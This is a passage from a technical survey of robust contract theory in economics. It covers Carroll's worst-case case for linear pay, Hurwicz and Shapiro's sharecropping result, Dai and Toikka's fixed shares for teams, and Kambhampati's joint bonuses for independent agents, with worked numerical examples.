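The agent must also have little to gain privately from bad actions. If an unknown action could bring him a private benefit of up to 0.1, the calculation is the same as if every action cost 0.1 more. The guarantee in the example falls from 0.25 to 0.17, and the best share rises to 0.59. If the private benefit could reach 3/4, no contract would guarantee anything. Carroll concludes that the model does not suit jobs in which the agent could steal the output.

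The optimality of linear pay depends on risk neutrality, but the general idea behind it does not. In a 2012 draft, Carroll shows that if the parties are risk-averse, the best contract makes the agent's utility an affine function of the principal's utility. If only the agent is risk-averse, each additional unit of output raises his pay by more than the last. For example, an agent whose utility is the square root of his pay might receive 1 when output is 2 and 4 when output is 6.

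Finally, the principal must not know all the actions available to the agent. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes a Russian school of control theorists who assume that she knows the agent's costs and reached the opposite conclusion about proportional pay. If cost rises with the square of output, paying a single rate per unit costs her twice as much as reimbursing the agent's costs.

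### An earlier result for sharecroppers

*Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information* (Hurwicz and Shapiro, 1978) gives an earlier worst-case argument for linear pay. A landlord hires a sharecropper whose cost of producing y is a·y². She knows this formula but not the value of a. If the sharecropper keeps a share k of the output, he produces k/(2a) and the landlord receives k(1 − k)/(2a), so among linear contracts an equal split is best for every value of a.

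Hurwicz and Shapiro compared the equal split with nonlinear schemes by the ratio of the landlord's profit to the most she could earn if she knew a. They could not use guaranteed profit because the largest possible surplus, 1/(4a), is close to zero when a is large, so no contract can guarantee her a positive profit. The equal split gives a ratio of 1/2 whatever a is, and every other scheme, including those with jumps and kinks, has a lower worst-case ratio.

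This result requires knowing much more about the agent's costs than Carroll's does. In a 1977 version of the paper, Hurwicz and Shapiro show that other schemes do better than the equal split if the landlord knows an upper or lower bound on a, or if cost is proportional to a different power of output. For example, if cost is proportional to the cube of output, giving the worker one third earns the landlord more than an equal split for every value of a.

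### Why the worst case, and why no probabilities

An obvious objection is that real employers do not maximise their worst case. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, replies that few of them assign probabilities to everything and maximise an average either. Reality lies somewhere between these extremes, and we can learn from studying each. He also suggests a looser reading, in which the contract provides a guarantee whatever the principal's aim. A share protects her even if she knows very little, which may help explain why shares are common even if nobody calculates a worst case. This reading is easier to believe, but it does not support the formula for the share, which holds only if the principal maximises her guarantee.

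Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, defend worst-case design in problems where the designer is unsure what the agents know. They want schemes to be portable, meaning that they still perform well in settings other than the ones they were designed for.

The worst case is worse for the principal than any single technology, because the worst unknown action changes with the contract. In the example, the worst unknown action for a share of 1/2 is free and produces 1/2. A principal who knew about that action could pay the agent almost nothing and keep nearly 1/2, twice her guarantee. Carroll proves that whenever the best share is positive, a principal who knew the technology could earn more than the guarantee by at least some fixed amount, whatever the technology is. Because of this gap, choosing the contract at random can help her.

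The principal cannot put probabilities on the agent's possible actions, yet she agrees with him about the probabilities of the results of each action. This may also seem odd, but Carroll argues that the risk in a given action comes from fairly familiar events, while whole technologies are too abstract to assign probabilities to. A sales manager may know how often a visit to a customer leads to a sale without being able to list everything a salesperson might do instead. The assumption is also weaker than it appears, since the proof uses the principal's estimates only for the known actions. For the others, she only needs to trust that the agent judges his own odds correctly.

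A principal who assigns probabilities to the possible technologies would generally tailor her contract to those probabilities. In 1987, Holmström and Milgrom already suspected that no model of this kind could fully explain why linear pay is so popular. Peter Diamond came close to an explanation in 1998, with a model in which the agent picks high or low effort and can then choose any distribution of results with the same average at no extra cost. A linear contract is optimal in this model, but Carroll notes that many other contracts do equally well.

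### Is the set of imagined actions too large?

The principal in this model need not be as fearful as she seems. Carroll shows that the results are the same if she thinks the agent has at most one unknown action, as long as it could be any action.

A more serious worry is that in the worst case the agent produces valuable output for free. Carroll therefore lets the principal know a minimum cost for each level of average output, and a linear contract is still optimal. For example, if she knows that producing e on average costs at least e²/8, a share of 1/2 guarantees her 0.29 instead of 0.25. If the minimum cost also depends on other things she observes, the best contract is affine in all of them. If it depends on the variance of output as well as the average, the best contract may be quadratic in output.

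Linear pay loses its special status if the principal fears only actions close to the ones she knows. Carroll describes work on this case, in which the principal keeps the contract designed for her best guess and gives the agent a small additional fraction of her profit. If her guess is wrong by a small amount ε, she loses on the order of √ε. In the example, a share of 1/4 only just covers the agent's cost, so even a free action that produces very little would tempt him away. If free actions can produce at most 0.1, raising the share to 0.28 is enough to keep him working, and the principal is sure of 0.72.

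The worst-case criterion favours linear pay only when the set of possible actions is rich enough. Kambhampati and colleagues list several worst-case models in which the best single contract is not linear, including Kambhampati's model of two independent agents.

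## Worst case when agents can affect each other's results

With one agent, the principal only has to worry that he will do something that pays him well and her badly. With several, she must also consider how they might affect one another's results. Dai and Toikka extend Carroll's worst-case model to teams and place no limit on how the agents' hidden actions can affect each other. They find that the best contract gives each agent a fixed share of the total value the team produces, even if the principal can measure what each agent produced.

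As in Carroll's model, the principal knows only some of the actions the agents can take. An unknown action by one agent may change a colleague's results even if the colleague works as before. The principal knows which results are possible and what each is worth. The agents know the whole technology, but contracts in the model cannot ask them to report it. Dai and Toikka give the argument step by step in their 2017 draft, and the published paper has the same main conclusions.

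Suppose each of two salespeople can work at a cost of 1/16 and be certain to make a sale worth 1/2. This is the only action the principal knows is available to them. If both work, the total value is 1 and the surplus is 7/8.

### A tournament that pays for nothing

Suppose the principal offers a prize b to whoever sells more and splits it if they tie. If both agents work, they tie and each earns b/2 − 1/16.

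Now suppose each agent also has a free action that the principal doesn't know about. If one agent uses it while the other works, he takes the other's customer, makes the only sale and earns the whole prize. If both use it, they undermine each other and neither sells anything, but each earns b/2. An agent who worked while the other used the free action would lose 1/16. Each agent therefore uses it whatever the other does. The principal gets nothing and still pays the prize, so her guarantee is −b, and she would do better to pay nobody.

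The tournament would guarantee the principal no more than zero, even if prizes cost her nothing. The free action could be stealing a colleague's output, claiming credit for it, or refusing to help him. Unlike in the earlier discussion of sabotage, the principal has no evidence that the agents can do any of this, but she cannot rule it out. The problem does not come from a nonlinear payment rule, since a tournament with a split prize is affine when each agent can only succeed or fail.

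### Interest alignment

In a tournament, whatever raises one agent's average pay lowers the other's. Dai and Toikka show that contracts with much milder conflicts can fail in the same way. A contract avoids such conflicts if it aligns the agents' interests, so that no two agents ever rank two distributions of results in opposite ways. One agent may still be indifferent between two distributions that another agent ranks.

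There is a simple way to test a contract for two agents. Draw a graph with agent 1's pay on the horizontal axis and agent 2's on the vertical axis, and mark a point for each possible result. The contract aligns the agents' interests if all the points lie on one ray that starts at some point and never slopes downward. For any number of agents, this means that agent i's pay has the form

w_i(y) = m_i + d_i·t(y),

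where m_i and d_i are constants that are not negative, and t(y) is the same number for everyone. The number t(y) works as a single score for the whole team. The principal may measure each agent's output separately, but she can use those measurements only through the score.

The table shows four schemes for the two salespeople, with agent 1's pay first in each pair.

| Scheme | Neither sells | Only agent 1 sells | Only agent 2 sells | Both sell | Affine? | Aligned? |
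|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize of 1/2, split on a tie | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | yes | no |
| Piece rate of 1/4 per sale | 0, 0 | 1/4, 0 | 0, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | yes | no |
| One quarter of total value each | 0, 0 | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/4, 1/4 | yes | yes |
| Bonus of 1/4 each if both sell | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | no | yes |

A piece rate fails the test, even though it is affine and neither agent's pay depends on the other's result. Agent 1 would rather be the only one to sell than have his colleague be the only one, and his colleague prefers the reverse. On the graph, the four points form a square. An affine contract that pays each agent mostly for his own sales and a little for his colleague's also fails, because the two agents weight the same sales differently.

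The joint bonus passes the test although it isn't affine, because the agents always want the same result. Alignment depends only on the agents' payments, not on whether the principal gains when the agents do. It also places no restriction on a contract for a single agent, so Dai and Toikka's result about alignment doesn't follow from Carroll's.

### The race to the bottom

To see how a piece rate can go wrong, suppose the principal pays each agent 1/4 for every sale he makes, half of what the sale is worth to her. If both work, each earns 1/4 − 1/16 = 0.1875 and the principal keeps 1/2.

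Now suppose each agent can stop working and poach his colleague's customers for free, at any of 17 levels of aggression. Label the levels 90, 85, 80 and so on down to 10, with lower numbers for more aggressive poaching. If both agents choose the same level, each makes a sale with that percentage chance. If they choose different levels, the agent with the lower number sells with a chance 8 percentage points above that number, and his colleague with a chance 8 points below it. An agent who works while his colleague poaches also sells with a chance 8 points below the colleague's number.

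1. If both work, either agent can gain by poaching at 90 instead. He then sells 98% of the time at no cost and earns 0.245.
2. His colleague, if he keeps working, now sells 82% of the time and earns 0.1425 after his cost. By poaching at 90 too, he earns 0.225.
3. When both poach at 90, either agent gains by moving to 85. This raises his own chance of a sale from 90% to 93% and lowers his colleague's from 90% to 77%. The colleague can then raise his chance back to 85% by choosing 85 as well, or to 88% by choosing 80.
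4. The same temptation exists at every number above 10. The only equilibrium, even if the agents may choose at random, is that both poach at 10.

Each agent then sells one time in ten, so the total value is 0.1 and the principal keeps 0.05. If the steps and the last number are smaller, she keeps even less. So the piece rate guarantees her nothing, even though it ties each agent's pay to the value he produces.

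In step 3, the agent who moves gains 3 percentage points and his colleague loses 13. Under a contract that pays each agent a quarter of the total value, he would lose from this move, because it lowers the total. The agents would still prefer light poaching to work, since it saves them the cost of working, but from 90 neither would gain by going further. The principal would then keep 0.45.

On the graph, the race is a staircase from near the square's top corner down to the origin. The agents take turns moving to a point that is better for the one who moves and much worse for the other, so both end up worse off. A staircase fits inside any region that has some area, although it takes more steps if the region is thin. No staircase fits on an upward ray, because a move that helps one agent never hurts the other.

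The race can begin only if the agents have a reason to abandon their known actions. Dai and Toikka classify the contracts that fail the test by that reason.

- In a tournament, no single result is best for every agent. Whatever the agents do with their known actions, at least one of them gets less than his highest possible pay, so he will switch to a free action that secures it.
- Under a piece rate, every agent likes best the result in which everyone succeeds. If reaching that result for certain costs at least one agent something, a free action that does almost as well is enough to tempt someone away.
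- If the agents can reach the result they all like best for certain and at no cost, they may have no reason to switch. But they would be just as willing to do this for no pay, so the principal does better with a contract that pays nothing.

A contract that fails to align the agents' interests therefore never guarantees more than paying nothing does. Under mild conditions, its guarantee is zero or less. One such condition is that the team's known actions cannot produce anything of value unless some agent bears a cost.

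### From alignment to fixed shares

The joint bonus is aligned but not linear, so alignment alone does not make pay linear. The other conditions needed for linear pay depend on who receives the money that does not go to the agents.

In a partnership with no outsider, the payments must add up to the value of the result. The worst result is worth 0 and no payment can be negative, so every partner receives 0 when it occurs. The ray on the graph therefore starts at the origin, so each partner always receives the same fraction of total pay. Since total pay equals the value of the result, v(y), partner i receives α_i·v(y), where the fractions α_i add up to 1. Dai and Toikka offer this as a reason why partnerships so often share profits in fixed proportions.

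Partners who know their technology can often overcome the free riding that Holmström described if they fine one member and pay the money to another. But such a rule makes one partner want a result that the other does not. Unless the partners can produce the most valuable result for certain and at no cost, the rule guarantees no more surplus than they would get by choosing their least costly known actions and producing nothing.

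A principal who keeps what the agents do not receive could pay them in many other ways that align their interests with one another. She should never pay a positive constant, since it doesn't affect what the agents do. The remaining contracts give each agent a fixed fraction of total pay, but she must still decide how total pay depends on the result. Dai and Toikka keep the agents' fractions the same and apply Carroll's one-agent argument to total pay. By that argument, setting total pay to some fixed share of the value guarantees her at least as much as any other rule for total pay.

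The gain from switching to a fixed share can be large. Suppose that a salesperson who works makes a sale 80% of the time, independently of his colleague, rather than always. The joint bonus with the highest guarantee then pays each agent 0.3125 if both sell and nothing otherwise. When both work, they earn the bonus 64% of the time. In the worst case, free actions that the principal doesn't know about reduce this to 24%, and neither agent sells anything the rest of the time. The principal keeps 0.375 when both sell, so the bonus guarantees her 0.09.

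If she instead gives each agent 31.25% of the total value, she pays the same amount when both sell but also pays something when only one does. Her guarantee rises to 0.15. Lowering each agent's share to about 28% raises it to 0.156.

The extra payment helps the principal because it makes the agents' known actions, which sometimes produce a single sale, more attractive. In the original example, an agent who works always makes a sale, so a single sale never happens when both work. Paying each agent a bonus of 1/4 for two sales then guarantees the principal 1/4, the same as the best linear contract. Dai and Toikka prove that if the known technology has full support and the principal's best guarantee is positive, every contract that achieves it is linear. Full support means that each known combination of actions either gives every possible result a positive probability or produces the worst result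 for certain.

For partners, a weaker condition is enough. If they cannot produce the most valuable result with certainty and at no cost, any balanced contract with the highest surplus guarantee must be linear. This holds as long as the guarantee is more than the partners would get by producing nothing at their lowest known costs.

### What fixed shares guarantee

Suppose agents 1 and 2 receive fixed shares s1 and s2 of the total value. Dai and Toikka calculate the principal's guarantee by defining a number P for each combination of actions:

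P = average total value − c1/s1 − c2/s2,

where c1 and c2 are the costs of the actions. If agent 1 alone changes his action, his payoff changes by s1 times the change in P. If agent 2 alone changes his, his payoff changes by s2 times the change in P. So whenever an agent gains by switching, P rises. The combination with the highest P is therefore an equilibrium, because no agent can gain by leaving it. Game theorists call a number with this property a potential.

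If the known actions produce E on average, then the highest P is at least E − c1/s1 − c2/s2, whatever other actions the agents have. Costs cannot be negative, so the average value in that equilibrium is at least as large. The principal keeps a fraction 1 − s1 − s2 of it, and her guarantee is therefore at least

(1 − s1 − s2)(E − c1/s1 − c2/s2).

The principal cannot count on more, because each agent in turn may have a lower-cost action that he slightly prefers. For example, suppose the two salespeople who always sell when they work each receive a quarter of the total value. Agent 1 can save his cost of 1/16 by switching to a free action. He bears only a quarter of any loss in value, so he prefers to switch as long as the total value falls by less than 1/4. Agent 2 can then do the same.

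The table shows such a case. It gives the total value, followed by the payoffs of agents 1 and 2.

| | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 uses a free action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 works | 1.00 (0.1875, 0.1875) | 0.76 (0.1275, 0.19) |
| Agent 1 uses a free action | 0.76 (0.19, 0.1275) | 0.52 (0.13, 0.13) |

Each agent does better with his free action whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium has a total value of 0.52. The principal keeps 0.26, and this amount falls towards her guarantee of 1/4 if the free actions are slightly less productive. Both agents would earn more if both worked. This is the free-rider problem again, and alignment doesn't remove it, because the agents want the same results but disagree about who should bear the costs of producing them.

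The best shares follow from the formula. If the principal raises agent i's share slightly, the value she may lose through him falls at a rate of c_i/s_i². For any given total share, she should equalise this rate across agents, so the shares should be proportional to the square roots of the costs. An agent whose work costs four times as much as his colleague's gets twice the share. With shares in these proportions that add up to s, the guarantee becomes

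(1 − s)(E − (√c1 + √c2)²/s).

This is the guarantee for a single agent whose cost is (√c1 + √c2)², so the best total share is (√c1 + √c2)/√E. The same steps work for any number of agents. If √E is larger than the sum of the square roots of all the costs, Σ√c_i, the principal can guarantee herself

(√E − Σ√c_i)²,

and agent i's share is √(c_i/E). This is the share he would get if he were the only agent and produced E alone at his own cost. It does not depend on what his colleagues' work costs, but the principal must pay every agent's share out of the same total.

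In the example, E is 1 and each cost is 1/16, so each share is 1/4 and the guarantee is (1 − 1/4 − 1/4)² = 1/4. If each cost is 1/4 instead, the formula gives shares of 1/2 each, which leave the principal nothing. The most she can guarantee herself is then zero, although the team's known surplus is 1/2.

Partners who keep the whole output have a surplus guarantee of E − (Σ√c_i)² when this is positive. For two partners, this equals

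E − c1 − c2 − 2√(c1·c2).

The first three terms are the known surplus, and the last is the loss from free-riding that remains when the partners choose the best shares. A larger team has one such loss term for each pair of partners. With costs of 1/16 each, the known surplus is 7/8 and the guarantee is 3/4. With costs of 1/4 each, the loss equals the known surplus, so the guarantee is zero. A principal can guarantee herself a profit exactly when partners could guarantee themselves a surplus, because she can offer the agents slightly reduced partnership shares and keep the remainder.

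The free-rider term grows quickly with team size. In every row of the table, the work produces 1 at a total cost of 1/8, which the agents share equally, so the known surplus is always 7/8.

| Number of agents | Total share the principal pays | Her profit guarantee | Surplus guarantee without a principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.42 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 71% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
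| 8 | no positive guarantee | 0 | 0 |

The principal also prefers a team in which one member bears most of the total cost. If the two salespeople's costs are 0.01 and 0.09 instead of 0.05 each, their shares are 10% and 30%, and her guarantee rises from 0.31 to 0.36.

If the principal knows several combinations of actions, she bases the contract on the one with the largest √E − Σ√c_i, which need not have the largest surplus. Suppose again that work costs each salesperson 1/4, and that she knows either can also do nothing for free. If only one works, the value is 1/2 and the surplus is 1/4, half the surplus when both work. But she can guarantee herself a profit of 0.04 by giving one salesperson 71% of the value and the other nothing, whereas a contract based on both working guarantees her nothing. Dai and Toikka conclude that only sufficiently productive teams are worth forming, even if forming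 them costs nothing.

### What the argument depends on

The case for fixed shares depends on which equilibrium the agents play, whereas the case against contracts that fail the alignment test does not, because the race to the bottom has only one equilibrium. In the poaching example, when each agent gets a quarter of the total value, the agents can settle at 90, but both poaching at 10 is also an equilibrium. The lower number determines the total, so neither agent can raise it alone. The principal's guarantee therefore relies on partial implementation, although Dai and Toikka's alternative rule for choosing an equilibrium also excludes the bad outcome here. A principal who fears that her agents might get stuck at 10 cannot rely on the formula.

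The race and the free riding also require that the agents cannot make binding agreements. Suppose they can, and can pay each other to keep them, as in some of the models of side deals with known technology. Two agents who together receive half of the total value then act like one agent with a share of 1/2 and a cost of 1/8. They would accept a fall in value of at most 1/4, so the principal's guarantee rises from 0.25 to 0.375. A piece rate of 1/4 per sale has the same guarantee, because it also pays the two agents half of the total value. The agents no longer gain by poaching from each other, since this only moves money between them.

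According to Dai and Toikka, fixed shares give some protection against collusion even when agents cannot make binding agreements. Any collusion that raises the agents' total pay also raises what the principal keeps, whereas in a tournament the agents can collect the same prize for less work. Fixed shares also give agents a reason to help each other, and to pass a task to whoever can do it best, when unexpected opportunities arise. The worst-case criterion does not reflect this benefit, because no such opportunity arises in the worst case.

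As with one agent, the protection is expensive if the principal's fears are unfounded. Suppose the salespeople, with their costs of 1/16, can only work or do nothing. A principal who knew this could pay a piece rate of 1/16 and keep 7/8. If she gives each salesperson a quarter share instead, she keeps 1/2.

Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, ask when linear contracts remain optimal if the principal contracts with an organisation instead of a single agent. They leave the organisation's internal structure open and identify a condition on how it responds to incentives. They also need a rich set of possible actions, as Carroll's earlier argument did.

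Dai and Toikka concede that not all teams use linear schemes, although their model predicts that they would. They see the worst case over every possible game as an extreme, and suggest that a principal who could rule out some games would have more freedom in choosing a contract. Kambhampati traces their result to games in which one agent's action directly affects another's productivity. In the poaching example, a principal who knew that her salespeople served separate territories could rule out every step of the race.

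## Worst case when agents work independently

Kambhampati asks which contract has the highest guarantee when the principal knows that one agent's choices cannot change another's results.

In his model, two agents each succeed or fail, and each success is worth 1 to the principal. Once the agents have chosen their actions, their results are independent. Both have the same available actions. The principal knows some of them and allows for the possibility of any others. The known actions all have a positive cost. She must offer both agents the same four wages, w11, w10, w01 and w00, and she assumes they will play the equilibrium she prefers.

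Every contract with the highest guarantee then pays an agent nothing if he fails, and pays a successful agent more if his colleague also succeeds (w01 = w00 = 0 and w11 > w10). Such a contract is joint, and it is nonaffine because w11 + w00 is larger than w10 + w01. The journal version, which Kambhampati published later in 2024, keeps this theorem and adds a result for agents who differ.

### No affine contract beats the best piece rate

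An affine contract pays agent 1 the amount α0 + α1·y1 + α2·y2. The principal can do at least as well with a piece rate, and the proof takes four steps.

1. Agent 1 cannot influence y2, so α0 + α2·y2 is a sum he receives whatever he does. Only the rate α1 affects his choice.
2. If the principal drops α0 and α2, each agent's best action stays the same. The equilibria therefore stay the same too, whatever unknown actions the agents have.
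3. She pays no more than before. When agent 1 fails, his whole pay is α0 + α2·y2, and limited liability prevents this from being negative.
4. The piece rate α1 therefore guarantees her at least as much as the affine contract did.

Step 3 also covers a negative rate on the colleague's result, which Kambhampati's definition of affine excludes.

Carroll's formula for one agent gives the best piece rate. Suppose there are two agents, and each has one known action, which succeeds for certain at a cost of 1/4. The best piece rate is then 1/2, which guarantees the principal 1/4 per agent. Giving each agent an equal share of the total guarantees her at most 0.09 per agent, because a share creates the same incentive as a piece rate of the same size but costs her twice as much when the agents are equally productive.

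### The same incentive at a lower price

Suppose the principal replaces the piece rate of 1/2 with a bonus of 1/2 that each agent earns only if both succeed. An agent whose colleague works knows that the colleague will succeed, so his own success still earns him 1/2. The contract is calibrated to the piece rate. In general, a calibrated contract pays a base amount w0 for a success and an extra b if the colleague succeeds too. If the intended action succeeds with probability p0, the two amounts satisfy

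w0 + b·p0 = the piece rate.

Suppose the agents also have a free action that succeeds slightly more than half the time. Under either contract, an agent whose colleague works prefers the free action, because it saves him 1/4 in effort and lowers his expected pay by slightly less than that. Both agents therefore use it. The piece rate then pays each agent about 1/4 on average, and the principal keeps about 1/4 per agent. The joint bonus pays each agent about 1/8, because both succeed only about a quarter of the time, and the principal keeps about 3/8 per agent.

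A principal who knew the technology would follow the informativeness principle and ignore the colleague's result when paying an agent. She gains from the joint bonus when the agents have found an easier way to work that she did not plan for. A piece rate still pays them the full rate for each success, whereas the joint bonus pays each agent less because his colleague is also shirking.

### Why relative pay does not help

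Relative pay moves in the wrong direction. Suppose an agent earns 0.7 if he succeeds alone and 0.3 if both succeed, and again has a free action that succeeds slightly more than half the time. If both agents use it, a success earns each of them about 0.5 on average. Working instead would raise an agent's chance of success by almost 1/2, which is worth just under 1/4 to him but costs him 1/4, so he stays with the free action.

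If his colleague worked, he would have even less reason to work, since his own success would earn him only 0.3, so the free action is best for him whatever the colleague does. The principal keeps about 1/4 per agent, as she does under the best piece rate.

The same construction works for any relative contract that pays nothing for failure. If both agents succeed with probability p, a success earns

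m = p·w11 + (1 − p)·w10

on average. There is always a free action that leaves an agent just willing to shirk when his colleague shirks too. In that equilibrium the principal earns what a piece rate of m would guarantee her, so she cannot do better than with the best piece rate. Her difficulty is that m rises when the agents become less productive, because an agent who succeeds is then more likely to be the only one.

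Paying for failure does not help either. For each result of the colleague, the principal can lower an agent's pay for success and for failure by the same amount until one of them is zero. This leaves incentives unchanged and saves her money. Three kinds of contract still pay for failure after this change.

- If the contract pays only for failure, the agents take a free action that never succeeds, and the principal earns nothing or less.
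- If it pays only when the two results match, the wage for joint failure rewards idleness, so she gains by removing it.
- If it pays only when the results differ, Kambhampati shows that its guarantee is no higher than that of the best piece rate. This is the hardest case, because he must also rule out equilibria in which the agents behave differently or choose at random.

### Agents who undercut each other

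The joint bonus of 1/2 earned the principal 3/8 per agent when the agents had one unknown action. With two unknown actions, the agents can end up less productive. Suppose one action costs 1/8 and succeeds slightly more than 3/4 of the time, and the other is free and succeeds slightly more than 5/12 of the time.

1. If an agent's colleague works, a success earns him 1/2. Saving 1/8 in cost then makes up for losing 1/4 in his chance of success, so he prefers the action that succeeds 3/4 of the time.
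2. His colleague follows. A success now earns only 3/4 of 1/2, or 3/8, so saving another 1/8 makes up for losing 1/3 in the chance of success. Each agent now prefers the free action.
3. Neither goes back. When the colleague succeeds 5/12 of the time, a success earns only about 0.21. Returning to the costlier action would raise an agent's pay by 0.07 and cost him 0.125.

When one agent shirks, the other's success is worth less, which makes further shirking more attractive. This cannot happen under a piece rate, because a success always earns the same amount. The table extends the example to more unknown actions, with costs spaced evenly between 1/4 and zero.

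| Number of unknown actions | Final chance of success | Principal's profit per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.330 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.281 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.233 |
| no limit | 0 | 0 |

With eight unknown actions, the joint bonus earns the principal less than the 1/4 that the piece rate guarantees. As the number of unknown actions grows without limit, her payoff approaches zero. A principal who considered only one way of shirking would think this contract much safer than it is.

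### The limit of the chain

When the steps become very small, a differential equation describes the agents' descent. Let t be the cost they have saved so far and p(t) their chance of success. Let D = w11 − w10, which for these contracts is the amount by which they fail the test for affine pay. When the colleague succeeds with probability p, a success earns m = w10 + D·p on average. Saving a little more cost, dt, makes up for a loss of dt/m in the chance of success, so

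dp/dt = −1/m.

Since m changes by D for each unit of p, m falls at the rate D/m. The square of m therefore falls at the constant rate 2D. The agents start at the known action, with p = p0 and cost c, and can save at most c. If p stays above zero until then, the final values are

m_end = √((w10 + D·p0)² − 2cD) and p_end = (m_end − w10)/D.

Otherwise p_end is zero. Kambhampati proves that no collection of unknown actions can lower the agents' most productive equilibrium below p_end, and that long enough chains bring it arbitrarily close to p_end. If the principal knows several actions, the limit is the highest p_end among them.

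At the end of the chain, she keeps p_end·(1 − m_end) per agent. At the opposite extreme, if the agents have a free action that always succeeds, she pays each of them w11 and keeps 1 − w11. Her guarantee per agent is the smaller of the two amounts.

In the example, p0 is 1 and c is 1/4. If the contract pays only a bonus b for joint success, then w10 = 0, D = b and

p_end = √(1 − 1/(2b)).

Each agent's average pay at that point is b·p_end², which equals b − 1/2. The principal keeps p_end − b + 1/2 per agent.

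| Bonus for joint success | Chance of success at the end of the chain | Profit per agent there | Profit per agent if both always succeed | Guarantee per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a bonus of 1/2, the number under the square root is zero, so the contract guarantees nothing. A larger bonus stops the chain earlier but costs more when both agents succeed. The two profits are equal at a bonus of 2/3, which guarantees 1/3 per agent. Adding a wage for succeeding alone does not raise the guarantee in this case, so the best contract pays 2/3 for joint success and nothing otherwise.

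### Why a small joint bonus always helps

A calibrated contract can do worse than the piece rate it replaces, as it does with the bonus of 1/2. But Kambhampati proves that there is always a calibrated contract that does better. In the example, the principal can keep w11 at 1/2 and gradually lower w10, the wage for succeeding alone.

| Wage for succeeding alone | Chance of success at the end of the chain | Average pay per success there | Guarantee per agent |
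|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (piece rate) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.261 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.268 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.240 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering w10 to 0.40 reduces the chance of success by about 0.03 and the pay for each success by about 0.05. The principal gains more from paying less per success than she loses from having fewer successes. For very small changes, the gain is exactly twice the loss, whatever the cost of the known action and its chance of success. She can therefore always improve on the best piece rate by moving a little of the pay into a joint bonus. If she moves too much, the loss from undercutting outweighs the saving in pay.

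Kambhampati's numerical results show that the principal should pay only for joint success when the known action creates a large surplus, and also for individual success when the surplus is small. If the known action costs 3/4 instead of 1/4, a contract that pays only for joint success guarantees her nothing, however large the bonus. The best contract then pays about 0.97 for joint success and 0.72 for succeeding alone. It guarantees her 0.032 per agent, compared with 0.018 under the best piece rate.

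### More agents and finer results

Kambhampati extends part of the argument to any number of identical agents, whose outputs can take many values. He considers contracts that pay agent i

(w0 + b × the average output of his colleagues) × his own output.

Each agent receives a share of his own output, and the share grows with his colleagues' output. If w0 is 0.4 and b is 0.2, an agent keeps half of his output when his colleagues produce 0.5 on average and 60% when they produce 1. Because outputs are independent, his expected pay depends only on the average output of each agent's action. The chain of undercutting therefore works as it does with two agents, with average output in place of the chance of success.

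Some contract of this form always guarantees the principal more than the best piece rate. Every affine contract guarantees at most as much as the best piece rate, so any optimal contract must be nonaffine and must make an agent's pay depend on his colleagues' results. The theorem does not show that an optimal contract exists in this larger setting or what form it takes, and nobody has proved that it must be joint. With many output levels, an agent's pay can rise with his colleague's output in some cases and fall in others, and Kambhampati's method does not cover such contracts.

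### Must the principal treat the agents equally?

Kambhampati requires equal treatment because the law or a sense of fairness may stop a firm from paying identical people differently. This restriction could matter because Winter's unequal bonuses, described earlier, rule out a bad equilibrium more cheaply than equal ones. Kambhampati compares the best equal contract with pairs of unequal piece rates and finds that whether the restriction matters depends on the cost of the known action.

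When this cost is 1/4, the joint bonus does better than piece rates. It guarantees 1/3 per agent on average, compared with 0.25 from equal piece rates and 0.31 from unequal rates of about 0.55 and 0.33. When the cost is 3/4, unequal piece rates of about 0.894 and 0.675 do better, guaranteeing 0.035 per agent compared with 0.032 for the best equal contract.

Unequal rates help because the agents share the same actions. An agent who receives 0.675 per success would never take the known action, which costs 3/4. But if the better-paid agent has an easier action that he prefers to the known one, the lower-paid agent has it too and takes it for less pay. The advantage disappears if the agents may have different unknown actions.

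### Must the agents have the same actions?

A contract with a joint bonus can guarantee more than the best piece rates even when the agents do not share the same actions. Kambhampati first showed this for agents who each have one unknown action of their own. His published paper extends the result to any number of unknown actions and to agents whose known actions also differ. Each agent then has his own base share and bonus.

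In the running example, the bonus of 2/3 keeps its entire guarantee even if the agents have different unknown actions. The potential from the previous section shows why. If the agents succeed with probabilities p1 and p2 at costs c1 and c2, define

P = (2/3)·p1·p2 − c1 − c2.

As before, the combination of actions with the highest P is an equilibrium. If both agents take the known action, P is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, so the highest P is at least 1/6, and p1·p2 is at least 1/4 in that equilibrium. The principal's total profit is p1 + p2 − (4/3)·p1·p2, which is at least 2/3, or 1/3 per agent, whenever p1·p2 is at least 1/4.

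### Which equilibrium do the agents play?

The bonus of 2/3 depends heavily on the assumption that the agents play the principal's preferred equilibrium. If doing nothing is free, this bonus, like other joint bonuses, has a second equilibrium in which both agents do nothing and the principal gets nothing.

The guarantee still holds if the agents never play an equilibrium that is worse for both of them than another, even if they play whichever remaining equilibrium the principal likes least. Under a joint contract that pays nothing for failure, an agent gains more from effort when his colleague is more productive. The game therefore has a most productive equilibrium, which both agents prefer to every other. Kambhampati proves that neither a piece rate nor an equal share of total output can be optimal when agents select equilibria this way. He conjectures that no other affine contract can be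 optimal either. The earlier proof does not settle this, because the terms the principal drops can affect which equilibrium the agents prefer.

A more cautious joint contract protects the principal without any assumption about how the agents coordinate. Kambhampati assumes only that each agent responds sensibly to what he expects the other to do, and expects the other to respond sensibly too. For example, the principal might pay 0.4 for succeeding alone and 0.6 for joint success.

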